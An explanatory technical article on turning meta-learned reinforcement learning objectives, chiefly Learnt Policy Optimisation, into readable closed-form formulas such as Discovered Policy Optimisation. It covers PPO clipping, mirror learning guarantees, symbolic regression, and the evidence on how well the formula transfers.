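# Turning meta-learned update rules into readable formulas

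## What a learned update rule is, and what replacing it with a formula means

An update rule is a function that uses a learner's experience, or the gradients of its error, to change its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. People have written most update rules by hand, as short formulas. Gradient descent, for example, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Meta-learning, an approach with roots in the late 1980s, trains the update rule as well. An outer process adjusts the rule according to how well learners perform after being trained with it.

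A meta-learned update rule is usually a neural network. It may work well, but people can't tell what it does by reading its weights, which makes it a black-box rule. Several research groups have tried to replace such networks with a closed form, meaning a short explicit formula built from standard operations. Sometimes a person plots the network's output and writes down an expression with the same shape, and sometimes a program searches for a formula that fits. Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

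### Policies, advantages and PPO

A reinforcement learning agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later rewards discounted. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The advantage $A(s,a)$ measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. It equals the expected return after taking $a$ in $s$, minus the expected return from $s$ when the policy chooses the action.

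Policy gradient methods make actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely. They estimate a direction of change for the policy's parameters $\theta$ from a batch of experience:

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\hat A\right]$$

The estimate is only trustworthy close to the policy that collected the batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that taking many steps on the same batch often produces destructively large policy changes. Their remedy, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses the probability ratio $r$, which is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's probability of it. Before any update $r = 1$. PPO maximizes

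$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\min\left(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right]$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint.

Clipping removes an action's gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favors, but keeps the gradient when the probability has moved the wrong way. For example, if $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an update raises an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.7, then $r = 1.4$. With an advantage of 2, the unclipped term is $1.4 \times 2 = 2.8$, the clipped term is $1.2 \times 2 = 2.4$, and the minimum is 2.4. The objective already reaches 2.4 at $r = 1.2$, a probability of 0.6, and is flat beyond that, so this action no longer pushes its probability up. If the advantage is −2 instead, the two terms are −2.8 and −2.4. The minimum is the unclipped −2.8, so the full gradient pushes the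 probability back down.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clipped objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. Without clipping or any other penalty, it was −0.39, because one task went very badly. PPO is still the reference point, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the clipped objective. The objective's shape, including the flat stretch beyond 1.2, was a design choice and was not derived from first principles. A different shape might train agents better, and meta-learning can search for one.

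### Training the rule in an outer loop

A neural network can replace several parts of a training loop, and the two that matter most here are the objective and the optimizer. The objective is the quantity whose gradient the learner follows. A network in this role reads experience and returns a number, as PPO's formula does. The optimizer receives the gradient of a fixed objective and returns the parameter change, $\Delta\theta = f(\nabla_\theta L)$. Plain gradient descent is the optimizer $f(g) = -\alpha g$ for a small constant $\alpha$. Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019) stress in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* that, unlike a learned objective, a learned optimizer only modulates the gradient of a fixed objective.

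Both kinds need two nested loops. In the inner loop the rule stays fixed while a learner trains under it. In the outer loop the rule's own weights $\phi$ change, so that future learners finish with a higher return. Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, write the outer goal as

$$F(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\eta(\pi_K)\,|\,\phi\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the expected return and $\pi_K$ is the policy after $K$ updates. The difficulty is that $\phi$ influences the final policy only through the whole training run.

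Evolution strategies get around this by trial. They add random noise $\epsilon$ to $\phi$, train a learner under each noisy copy of the rule, and move $\phi$ towards the noise that produced good learners, using the identity

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}\left[F(\phi + \sigma\epsilon)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(\phi + \sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\right]$$

with $\sigma$ setting the size of the noise. The method needs final scores and no derivatives of the training run, but every score costs a training run. Houthooft and colleagues (2018), in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, used 256 parallel workers for 5,000 outer steps, which comes to about 1.3 million (short) inner training runs.

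Meta-gradients use calculus instead. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) apply the update to one stretch of experience, measure the changed learner on a later stretch, and use the chain rule to find how the rule's parameters affected that measurement. This gives feedback after a few updates rather than a full run. Practitioners usually cut the chain short to keep the computation manageable, which introduces bias.

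Xu and colleagues tuned only two quantities on Atari games, the discount factor and a parameter that controls how far the learner relies on its own value estimates. Both have names and textbook meanings, so the result is easy to read. A learned rule is harder to read when $\phi$ consists of thousands of unnamed weights.

### Why anyone wants a formula

The early learned objectives contain little that a person can read. The network in *Evolved Policy Gradients* processes the last 512 or 1,024 steps of experience through several layers and also has a small memory. On the families of simulated robots used for meta-learning, it trained policies faster than PPO did. Houthooft and colleagues could investigate what the network computed only by observing its effects. Its gradients had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with PPO's. Most updates changed the policy little, with occasional sudden jumps,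 and the learners tried several directions before settling on one. These observations describe the rule's behaviour but don't provide a formula for it, so someone who wanted to use the rule elsewhere would still need the network.

MetaGenRL, the system of Kirsch and colleagues, has an objective network of about 15,000 parameters that processes each episode backwards so that it can credit an action for what came later. In principle, such a network could represent standard techniques for reducing noise in the gradient, but Kirsch and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is difficult to tell in practice whether it does. Lu and colleagues observe that neither system led to a new analytical algorithm, and suggest this may be because the learned objectives are hard to interpret.

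A formula is most obviously useful because people can read it. *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022), a review, counts a model as interpretable if a person can succinctly trace how its output depends on its input. Given a formula for an objective, a researcher can see at which ratio it stops rewarding an action, and can ask whether that cutoff is a good idea or an accident of the tasks used in meta-learning. Formulas also help with proofs. Checking the slope of a one-line expression at a point is a calculus exercise, whereas checking it for a general network can be hard.

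Formulas can also take less compute to run, which matters for an optimizer that acts on every parameter at every step. The evidence on this from large models is mixed. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) replaced blocks in one to seven layers of a language model with formulas, which raised throughput by 2–19% but reduced predictive quality. They attribute most of that reduction to compressing the blocks' many inputs before fitting the formulas. Finally, a formula is easier for others to adopt. Schulman and colleagues presented PPO as a change of a few lines to an existing program, and a 15,000-parameter network can't be adopted that way.

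### Mirror learning: which objectives come with a guarantee

A proof about a learned objective needs a theorem that covers it. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, provide one for a broad class of algorithms. Given the current policy $\pi_k$, a mirror learning algorithm assigns each candidate $\pi$ for the next policy a score,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\beta,\,a\sim\pi}\left[A(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu}\left[\mathfrak{D}(\pi|s)\right]$$

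and moves to the candidate with the highest score. The candidates may be all policies or only those in some neighbourhood of $\pi_k$. Both terms are measured relative to $\pi_k$, and $\beta$ and $\nu$ are distributions that weight the states. The first term favours actions with high advantage. The second subtracts the drift function $\mathfrak{D}$, a penalty for moving away from the old policy. A valid drift function must meet three conditions:

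1. It is never negative.
2. It is zero when the new policy equals the old one.
3. Its gradient with respect to the new policy is also zero there.

If they hold, the expected return never falls from one update to the next, and it converges to the best achievable return. Keeping the old policy scores exactly zero, because its average advantage and its drift are both zero. The maximizing policy therefore scores at least zero, so its expected advantage is at least as large as its drift, which is not negative. Hence the new policy is no worse than the old one. Convergence follows from the gradient condition. Since the penalty has zero gradient at the old policy, it cannot cancel the gradient of the advantage there, so the algorithm cannot stall at a policy that still has room to improve.

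PPO fits this template, although its designers did not have it in mind. Write the clipped objective as the unclipped term $rA$ minus whatever the clipping takes away. What it takes away is

$$rA - \min\left(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r)A\right) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\left[r - \mathrm{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\right]A\right)$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The average of $rA$ over the old policy's actions equals the average of $A$ over the new policy's actions, so the remaining term is the one that mirror learning asks for. In the example above, with $r = 1.4$ and $A = 2$, the drift is $(1.4 - 1.2) \times 2 = 0.4$, and $2.8 - 0.4$ gives the 2.4 found before. With $A = -2$ the bracket is negative, the drift is 0, and the full −2.8 stands. For any ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 the drift is exactly zero, which settles the second and third conditions, and a ReLU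 is never negative.

Kuba and colleagues argue that this membership helps explain why PPO performs so well. The older explanation was that PPO keeps each policy change within a fixed size, but experiments they cite showed that it does not. The scores in the original PPO paper don't fit the new explanation well either. A drift of zero everywhere also satisfies all three conditions, and it yields the unclipped objective, which scored −0.39. The PPO variant with an adaptive penalty falls outside the framework, because rescaling the penalty after each update makes it discontinuous. Yet that variant reached 0.74 at its best setting, slightly above the 0.72 of the best fixed penalty, which falls within the framework.

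The theorem assumes that every update finds the exact maximum with exact advantages, while a real program takes a few gradient steps on a sample. So the guarantee rules out only one kind of failure in an idealized algorithm, and experiments are still needed to find which of the infinitely many valid drift functions lead to fast learning. Meta-learning can keep the theorem's conditions and learn the rest of the drift function. Lu and colleagues did this with a neural drift function in Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), and then modelled their closed-form Discovered Policy Optimisation on it.

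### How symbolic regression finds a formula

Symbolic regression automatically searches for a formula that fits data, including the formula's structure. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source symbolic regression program that researchers have also applied to learned update rules.

In a toy example, a learned optimizer has two inputs, the current gradient $g$ and a running average of past gradients $m$, which vary independently around zero with variance 1. Its output is almost exactly $-0.1(g + 0.9m)$, apart from small irregularities with a mean square of 0.00001. Nobody knows this formula, and the program receives only a list of inputs and outputs.

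The search represents every candidate formula as an expression tree, with operators at the internal nodes and variables or constants at the leaves. The true formula has seven nodes: two multiplications, one addition, $g$, $m$ and two constants. The search begins with a population of small random formulas. It repeatedly draws a few of them, usually picks the fittest, copies it and changes the copy. A mutation might replace a plus with a minus, slightly change a constant, or insert or delete a node. Crossover exchanges branches between two formulas. If one parent is $-0.1 \times g$ and the other is $(g + m) \times m$, exchanging the leaf $g$ in the first for the branch $(g + m)$ in the second produces $-0.1 \times (g + m)$, which is nearly right, and $g \times m$, which is useless and which the search will probably discard.

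Constants need to be tuned separately from a formula's structure. Suppose a mutation turns $-0.095(g + m)$ into $-0.095(g + 3m)$. The new tree has the right structure, but with the random constant 3 its mean squared error is about 0.038, which is worse than that of a formula that always outputs zero. *Efficient Constant Optimization for Symbolic Regression with GPU-Accelerated Tree-Based Genetic Programming* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of evolutionary search, which can discard a promising structure because its constants are wrong. PySR therefore alternates between evolving the formulas, simplifying them algebraically, and tuning their constants with a conventional numerical optimizer. It simplifies only occasionally because a redundant formula is sometimes one mutation away from a good one. For example, $x \cdot x - x \cdot x$ equals zero, but a single mutation makes it $x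 \cdot x - x \cdot y$.

The program returns the best formula it has found at each length. In the toy case the list would look like this:

| Nodes | Formula | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0$ | 0.01811 |
| 3 | $-0.1g$ | 0.00811 |
| 5 | $-0.095(g + m)$ | 0.00006 |
| 7 | $-0.1(g + 0.9m)$ | 0.00001 |

These formulas form a Pareto front, meaning that lowering the error of any of them requires a longer formula. Even longer formulas could lower the error slightly more by imitating the irregularities. PySR's standard criterion for choosing among them, as Tan and colleagues describe it, favours the formula with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per added node. The drops here are 0.40, 2.45 and 0.90, so the criterion selects the five-node formula, which omits the fact that the optimizer weights $m$ less than $g$. That omission may not matter to a reader who wants the gist,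 but it may matter to someone who plans to train networks with the formula.

The formula a search returns also depends partly on chance. *Symbolic Emulators for Cosmology* (2025) notes that runs differing only in their starting populations can return very different expressions. Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, lists constants that are hard to optimize and formulas that grow needlessly complex among the field's long-standing problems. A formula from such a search is therefore one description of the data, and another run might have produced a different one that fits about as well.

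### Four things that can survive the replacement

Symbolic distillation is the use of symbolic regression on a trained network. Researchers record the inputs and outputs of the network, called the teacher, fit formulas to them, choose one and use it in place of the network. Judging whether this has worked involves four questions.

Fidelity is how closely the formula's outputs match those of the learned rule it replaces. In-distribution performance is how well learners do under the formula on the tasks used for meta-learning, and out-of-distribution performance is how well they do on other tasks. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the two kinds of performance separately because learned rules for reinforcement learning often transfer poorly. The last criterion is whether mathematical guarantees still hold.

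A formula can closely match the learned update rule and still perform poorly. A training run applies the rule thousands of times, and in reinforcement learning each change to the policy also changes the experience it learns from next. A small error that always points the same way can accumulate and do more harm than a larger one that averages out. A low average error can also hide large errors on rare but important inputs.

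A formula that imperfectly reproduces a network can even generalize better than the network. Tan and colleagues trained a network on one simulated trajectory of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and distilled part of the network into formulas. The original network predicted its training trajectory best, but the version with formulas had a substantially lower average error over 200 trajectories from random starting points. The researchers suggest that the original network had overfitted. This was a physics problem, and the formulas did not have to train anything, so whether the same happens with update rules still has to be tested.

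Guarantees are the easiest property to lose without noticing. Suppose a learned drift function is exactly $0.3(r-1)^2$, and the search returns $0.3(r-1)^2 + 0.01(r-1)|A|$. For ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 and advantages between −2 and 2, the two differ by at most 0.004. But the extra term has a nonzero slope at $r = 1$, so when the available actions have advantages of different sizes, slightly shifting probability away from the actions with large advantages, good or bad, makes the total drift negative. Two of the three conditions fail and the convergence theorem no longer applies, even if learners trained with the formula score as well as before. Deleting the extra term by hand would repair the formula, but with a fitting error this small, nobody would have a reason to look for it.

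## Plotting a learned objective and fitting a formula by hand

Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO) is a neural drift function that Lu and colleagues trained and then replaced with a two-line formula. They plotted the network's effect on the policy, decided which features mattered, and wrote an expression with those features by hand, without automatic search. This was much easier because, before training, they had given the network very few inputs and a structure that fixes part of the function's shape.

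### A drift network that cannot break the conditions

For each sampled action, the network's inputs depend only on the probability ratio $r$ and the advantage $A$. Lu and colleagues normalise the advantage within each batch, which usually means subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation, so values beyond 3 or −3 are rare. To help the network learn complicated shapes, they compute eight inputs from these two numbers. Four are $1-r$, $\log r$ and the squares of both, and the other four are the same quantities multiplied by $A$. All eight are zero when $r = 1$. The network has no biases, the constants that layers normally add to their weighted sums, so its output is zero when all its inputs are zero, whatever the weights are. This satisfies one of the drift conditions, that the penalty is zero when the policy has not changed.

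To meet the other two conditions, the output passes through a slightly shifted ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \xi)$ with $\xi = 10^{-6}$, so the drift can't be negative. Close to $r = 1$, the network's output is smaller than $\xi$, so the ReLU returns exactly zero. The drift is therefore flat on a small interval around $r = 1$, and its gradient there is zero. Without the shift, it could have a sharp corner at $r = 1$. Since this holds for every setting of the weights, the outer loop can change them freely and the resulting algorithm will still be covered by the theorem of Kuba and colleagues.

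The main version also starts from PPO. The full drift function is

$$f(r,A) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tilde f(r,A) - \xi + \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\left[r - \mathrm{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\right]A\right)\right)$$

where the inner ReLU is PPO's drift and $\tilde f$ is the network, which has one hidden layer of 128 units. With eight inputs and one output, that makes 1,152 weights. While the network's output is small, the rule is almost PPO, and training only has to learn a correction. Lu and colleagues found that this start led to better performance and better transfer to other tasks. They also describe it as a direct test of PPO, because if PPO's drift were already the best one, the correction could simply stay at zero. The correction did not stay at zero, but a noisy search would probably have moved it anyway. The real test is whether the corrected rule trains better agents.

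Meta-training used a single task, Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. Ant is part of Brax, a physics simulator that runs thousands of copies of a task in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). The outer loop used evolution strategies with a population of 32 for 672 generations, or about 21,500 complete training runs of 30 million simulated steps each. Meta-training took two days on one machine with four GPUs. Performance was still rising at the end, so LPO and a formula modelled on it both reflect an unfinished search.

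The exact choice of inputs doesn't seem to matter much. Lu and colleagues repeated the meta-training with several other sets of transformations, for 208 generations to save computation, and the resulting rules also performed well. Adding cubic terms in $r$ brought no improvement, according to *DPO Rebuttal*, an undated draft of replies to the paper's peer reviewers (DPO here stands for Discovered Policy Optimisation). According to the draft, the network doesn't take the state as an input because a state means something different in every task, whereas a ratio and a normalised advantage exist wherever the policy is stochastic.

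### Learning the drift without PPO

A second network, LPO-Zero, had to learn its drift function from scratch. According to the paper's main text, it had two hidden layers of 256 units and was meta-trained on five Brax tasks, but the appendix lists one hidden layer of 256 units and four tasks (Ant, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Fetch).

Meta-training LPO-Zero took two days on 350 accelerator chips. It involved about 400 outer updates, each using 350 pairs of training runs, for a total of roughly 280,000 runs, thirteen times as many as for LPO. LPO-Zero still performed much worse than LPO. This suggests that a good starting point can help more than a large amount of computation, although the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of starting from PPO because the two set-ups also differ in their tasks and networks.

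LPO-Zero learned an objective that stops rewarding a change in the policy at a particular ratio, much as PPO does, although the network had no built-in clipping threshold. It does this only for negative advantages. The draft *DPO Rebuttal* argues for keeping LPO-Zero in the paper because its objective resembles LPO's, and takes the resemblance as a sign that meta-learning finds real concepts of reinforcement learning. The resemblance is partial, since LPO-Zero did not learn PPO's clipping for positive advantages.

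### Why the plot shows a slope

For one sampled action, a mirror learning objective has the value

$$L(r,A) = rA - f(r,A)$$

Lu and colleagues could have plotted $L$, but they plotted its derivative with respect to $r$. The policy's parameters $\theta$ affect $L$ only through the ratio, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial r}\,\nabla_\theta r$$

The derivative, or slope, determines whether a gradient step makes the action more or less probable, and how strongly. Two objectives that differ by any function of $A$ alone train every policy identically, even though they can look different on a plot of $L$. *DPO Rebuttal* favors the slope because the objective itself may contain components that do not depend on the policy.

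The plot is a heat map with the ratio on the horizontal axis, the advantage on the vertical axis, and colour for the slope. The update raises an action's probability where the slope is positive and lowers it where the slope is negative. The lines $r = 1$ and $A = 0$ divide the map into four quadrants. The upper right contains good actions that have become more probable, and the lower left contains bad actions that have become less probable. The other two quadrants contain actions whose probability has moved the wrong way. On PPO's map, the slope equals $A$ except where clipping sets it to zero, which happens beyond $1 + \epsilon$ in the upper right and below $1 - \epsilon$ in the lower left.

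Every update begins on the line $r = 1$, because the new policy starts as a copy of the old one. The ratios then spread out as the learner takes repeated gradient steps on the same batch. With the Ant settings, the learner splits each batch into 32 minibatches and goes through it four times, which makes 128 steps, so actions reach the outer parts of the map.

### What LPO's map looks like

In the lower left quadrant, LPO's slope turns positive over a large region, roughly where $r < 1 - \epsilon$. These are actions with negative advantage whose probability has already dropped a lot. PPO would leave their probability alone, but LPO pushes it back up, a feature called rollback. An action that looks bad therefore loses only a limited amount of probability in each update, and the agent keeps trying it at a moderate rate. This could help if the action only looked bad because the policy had not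 yet learned what to do after it. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and Tan, 2020) had already used rollback, and Lu and colleagues cite it for the term.

In the upper right quadrant, the slope falls off gradually as the ratio grows, whereas PPO's drops to zero at $1 + \epsilon$. The slope also becomes small for the largest advantages. Lu and colleagues call this cautious optimism. The rule is more optimistic than PPO because it keeps raising the probability of good actions after the ratio passes $1 + \epsilon$, but it is cautious about the most extreme advantages. Advantages are estimates that depend on a second learned network, the critic, and an unusually large estimate is more likely than a typical one to be wrong.

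The two halves of the map therefore differ, whereas PPO treats good and bad actions symmetrically. Lu and colleagues argue that the asymmetry makes sense. Raising the probability of a good action may strengthen an action that already dominates the policy, but it may also help the agent explore one it has just discovered. Lowering the probability of a bad action always reduces exploration of that action and shifts probability towards the others, so there is more reason to limit updates for bad actions.

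Both features should keep the policy's probability spread over more actions. Entropy measures this spread, and practitioners often add a term to the objective that rewards it. LPO has no such term. In 10 training runs on Ant, entropy fell under every method, but it stayed significantly higher under LPO and the later formula than under PPO. This is consistent with the exploration explanation, but it doesn't show that the extra entropy makes the agents better, and the measurement comes from the task on which LPO was meta-trained.

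Similar features have appeared in other training runs. Lu and colleagues found that drift networks trained on other single Brax tasks generally had similar characteristics, and they chose the one from Ant for readability. Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, retrained LPO on a small video game with training time as an extra input. They again found rollback and optimism early in training, but both had reversed by the end of training.

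LPO's slope also has sharp spikes close to $r = 1$ in the upper left and lower right quadrants of the map, and these recur across networks. Since every update starts at $r = 1$, many actions pass through this region, and the spikes could well have been important. Lu and colleagues tried adding them to their formula but left them out because performance did not improve. LPO-Zero has no such spikes, and they guess that the spikes are mostly artifacts of how the network is parameterised. Recurrence across networks was evidently not a sufficient reason to keep a feature, and they had to test the spikes in the formula to distinguish them from the features worth keeping.

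### The formula and its slope

The closed-form drift function of Discovered Policy Optimisation has one case for each sign of the advantage:

$$f(r,A) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}\left((r-1)A - \alpha\tanh\left((r-1)A/\alpha\right)\right) & A \ge 0 \\ \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\log(r)A - \beta\tanh\left(\log(r)A/\beta\right)\right) & A < 0 \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.6$. An appendix proves that it meets the drift conditions.

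The function $\tanh$ is almost a straight line of slope 1 near zero and levels off at 1 for large inputs. So $x - \alpha\tanh(x/\alpha)$ is tiny for small $x$ and grows almost as fast as $x$ for large $x$. With $\alpha = 2$, it is 0.0007 at $x = 0.2$, 0.08 at $x = 1$ and 1.19 at $x = 3$. The penalty is negligible at first and gradually cancels more of the reward, with no threshold.

When $x$ is negative, the expression inside the ReLU is also negative, so the drift is zero. This happens in the upper left and lower right quadrants, where the policy has moved against the direction the advantage favours. Both the formula and PPO match the unclipped objective there, so they differ only where the policy has moved in the favoured direction.

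Differentiating shows how the formula produces the two features. Take a positive advantage and $r > 1$, and write $x = (r-1)A$. The derivative of $x - 2\tanh(x/2)$ with respect to $x$ is $\tanh^2(x/2)$, and the derivative of $x$ with respect to $r$ is $A$. Subtracting the drift's slope from that of $rA$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = A\left[1 - \tanh^2\left(\frac{(r-1)A}{2}\right)\right]$$

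The bracket is 1 at $r = 1$ and shrinks towards zero, so the slope never becomes negative. When an action has become twice as probable, $r = 2$. If $A = 1$, then $\tanh(0.5) \approx 0.46$ and the slope is about 0.79. If $A = 3$, then $\tanh(1.5) \approx 0.91$ and the slope is about 0.54. The better action is now pushed less strongly than the other, although at $r = 1$ it was pushed three times as strongly. The two slope curves cross at about $r = 1.83$. Lu and colleagues point out that LPO's curves cross in the same way and that the formula reproduces this detail.

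For a given ratio $r$, the push is strongest where $(r-1)A$ is about 1.54, and weaker for larger advantages. At $r = 2$ that means an advantage of 1.54. At $r = 1.2$ it means 7.7, which hardly ever occurs, so early in an update, while ratios are still near 1, actions with larger advantages still get stronger pushes. Large advantages start to weaken the push only after the update has raised the action's probability.

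For a negative advantage and $r < 1$, the same steps with $x = A\log r$ (whose derivative is $A/r$) give

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = A\left[1 - \frac{1}{r}\tanh^2\left(\frac{A\log r}{0.6}\right)\right]$$

The factor $1/r$ makes rollback possible. As $r$ falls, $\tanh^2$ approaches 1 while $1/r$ keeps growing, so the bracket eventually becomes negative. A negative advantage times a negative bracket is positive, so the update raises the action's probability again. For $A = -1$ the sign changes near $r = 0.56$, and for $A = -2$ near $r = 0.70$.

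The following table compares the slopes with those of PPO at $\epsilon = 0.2$.

| Advantage $A$ | Ratio $r$ | PPO | Discovered Policy Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 3 | 2.93 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |
| −2 | 0.9 | −2 | −1.75 |
| −2 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.03 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.85 |

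The two rules nearly agree close to $r = 1$. Further out, the formula often permits larger changes in probability. An action with advantage 2 whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7 has a ratio of 1.4, and PPO stops increasing its probability. The formula still gives it a slope of 1.71, or 86% of full strength. An action with advantage −1 continues to lose probability well past PPO's threshold of 0.8, and the update reverses only when the ratio is below 0.56.

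The ratio at which the reversal happens rises as the advantage becomes more negative. It is about 0.41 for $A = -0.5$, 0.56 for $A = -1$, 0.70 for $A = -2$ and 0.76 for $A = -3$. Surprisingly, then, the worse an action looks, the less probability it can lose in one update before the reversal. This mirrors the caution about large positive advantages, and it is far easier to notice in an equation than in a network's weights. Rollback only slows the decline of a bad action, though, because the ratio returns to 1 when the next batch begins. An action that stops at 0.56 three times in a row keeps about 18% of its original probability.

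The objective itself, as opposed to its slope, shows another contrast with PPO. For a positive advantage and $r > 1$ it simplifies to

$$L = A + 2\tanh\left(\frac{(r-1)A}{2}\right)$$

Raising an action's probability can therefore never add more than 2 to the objective, whether the advantage is 1 or 10. Under PPO it can add at most $0.2A$, which grows with the advantage. When the advantage is negative, PPO's objective is flat below $r = 0.8$, so an action's probability can fall to zero without changing the objective further. The formula's objective instead falls without limit as $r$ approaches zero. With $A = -1$, for instance, it is −1 at $r = 1$, about −0.69 at the turning point of 0.56, and −1.80 at $r = 0.1$, so almost eliminating a bad action in a single update scores worse than leaving its probability unchanged.

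The formula drops PPO's clipping threshold, and Lu and colleagues describe it as parameter-free, but it still contains the constants 2 and 0.6, which play a similar role. When a reviewer asked how performance depends on them, *DPO Rebuttal* replied that these values are needed to reproduce LPO accurately and are part of the model, not settings to tune. This explains where the constants came from but leaves open whether 1.5 and 0.5 would train agents just as well. The paper also doesn't measure how closely the formula matches LPO, and relies instead on their heat maps looking alike.

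### How well the formula trains agents

Lu and colleagues compared PPO, LPO and the formula on eight Brax tasks: Ant, Humanoid, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Reacher, Grasp, Fetch and ur5e. Only one of the eight had been used in meta-training. They ran each method with 10 random seeds per task. The formula performed as well as LPO, the network it was modelled on, and both beat PPO on most of the tasks, with less variation between runs.

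The comparison favoured PPO in some ways. Brax comes with PPO settings for each task, such as the total number of steps and the number of passes over each batch, and the researchers used these for the new rules without retuning. They also added advantage normalisation to Brax's version of PPO because it improved PPO on most tasks. But the comparison also favoured the new rules, because LPO had learned its drift function in Brax, with the settings for Ant. The 10 seeds show how much the agents vary, but all of the formula's results come from one expression modelled on one network.

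A second test used four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games: Breakout, Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders. The researchers tuned the settings for PPO and reused them for LPO and the formula, again with 10 seeds. They again report better performance than PPO. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the Brax results, because a drift function learned from a walking robot was used to train agents that play games.

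The paper's conclusion nevertheless warns that the method could overfit to details of one code base. LPO is built on Brax's implementation of PPO, many of whose design decisions favour wall-clock speed over sample efficiency. A drift function may work well partly because it compensates for those decisions.

A test outside that code base gave some support to the worry. After a reviewer asked for experiments in other domains, the researchers reimplemented the formula in PyTorch, a different programming library, and ran it in MuJoCo, an older physics simulator. According to *DPO Rebuttal*, it "did not work that well (at least with PPO hyperparameters)". In that draft, the researchers wrote that more tuning might help, but that meta-learning had probably found an algorithm that is optimal for its particular implementation and test framework. They also noted that Brax's PPO works poorly in MuJoCo.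 The published paper keeps the general warning but omits the experiment.

The poor result in MuJoCo matters because the original PPO paper reported its robotics results there. In a competition entry for the same work, Lu and colleagues noted that the Brax tasks closely resemble those MuJoCo tasks, and wrote that the formula or a later variant could plausibly become the next widely used standard algorithm. If the tasks are that similar, the poor result probably has more to do with the surrounding program than with the tasks, as the overfitting explanation predicts. The draft gives no scores, so we can't tell how large the failure was or whether a few days of tuning would have fixed it.

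There is little independent evidence about the formula. Stoix, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, lists Discovered Policy Optimisation among its implementations, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. So the formula has been as easy to adopt as its designers hoped, but a listing doesn't measure performance. Goldie and colleagues later retrained LPO on Ant and on MinAtar and distilled it automatically, but they did not include the hand-fitted formula in their comparison. The evidence therefore best supports the fairly narrow claim that the formula preserved LPO's performance in the researchers' own experiments on Brax and MinAtar.

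### What fitting by hand depends on

The method depends first on having few inputs. One heat map can show an entire function of two variables. A third input would require a series of maps, and with twenty inputs each map would show only a thin slice of the function, with the other eighteen inputs fixed at values somebody has to choose. When designing LPO, Lu and colleagues considered giving the network other information, such as statistics on training progress or facts about the task. They decided against it partly because many inputs would have made the learned function hard to analyse. This choice made LPO easier to read but restricted what it could learn.

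It also helps that the network has no memory. LPO's output for an action depends only on that action's current ratio and advantage, so the same point on the map always has the same slope. The output of the objective network in *Evolved Policy Gradients* also depends on earlier experience, so no single map could describe it.

PPO also helped because its drift function was already a known formula of the same two variables, so the researchers could compare its map with LPO's. Rollback and the gradual decline for positive advantages stand out in LPO's map because PPO's is flat in the same places. Without this comparison, it would have been harder to tell which parts of LPO's map were worth explaining.

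Finally, the researchers had to decide which features to keep and which functions to use for them. They kept two features and dropped the spikes. They chose $\tanh$, but other functions would have worked. For positive advantages, a slope of $A\exp\left(-(r-1)^2A^2/4\right)$ also declines gradually and makes the curves for different advantages cross. At $r = 2$, this slope is 0.78 for an advantage of 1, almost the same as in the published formula, and 0.32 for an advantage of 3, where the published formula gives 0.54. The two maps would be hard to tell apart by eye over the range where most actions lie. Choosing between such formulas requires either a numerical measure of how closely each matches the learned objective or more training runs. The researchers relied on training runs when they rejected the spikes.

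## Analysing the internal state of learned optimizers

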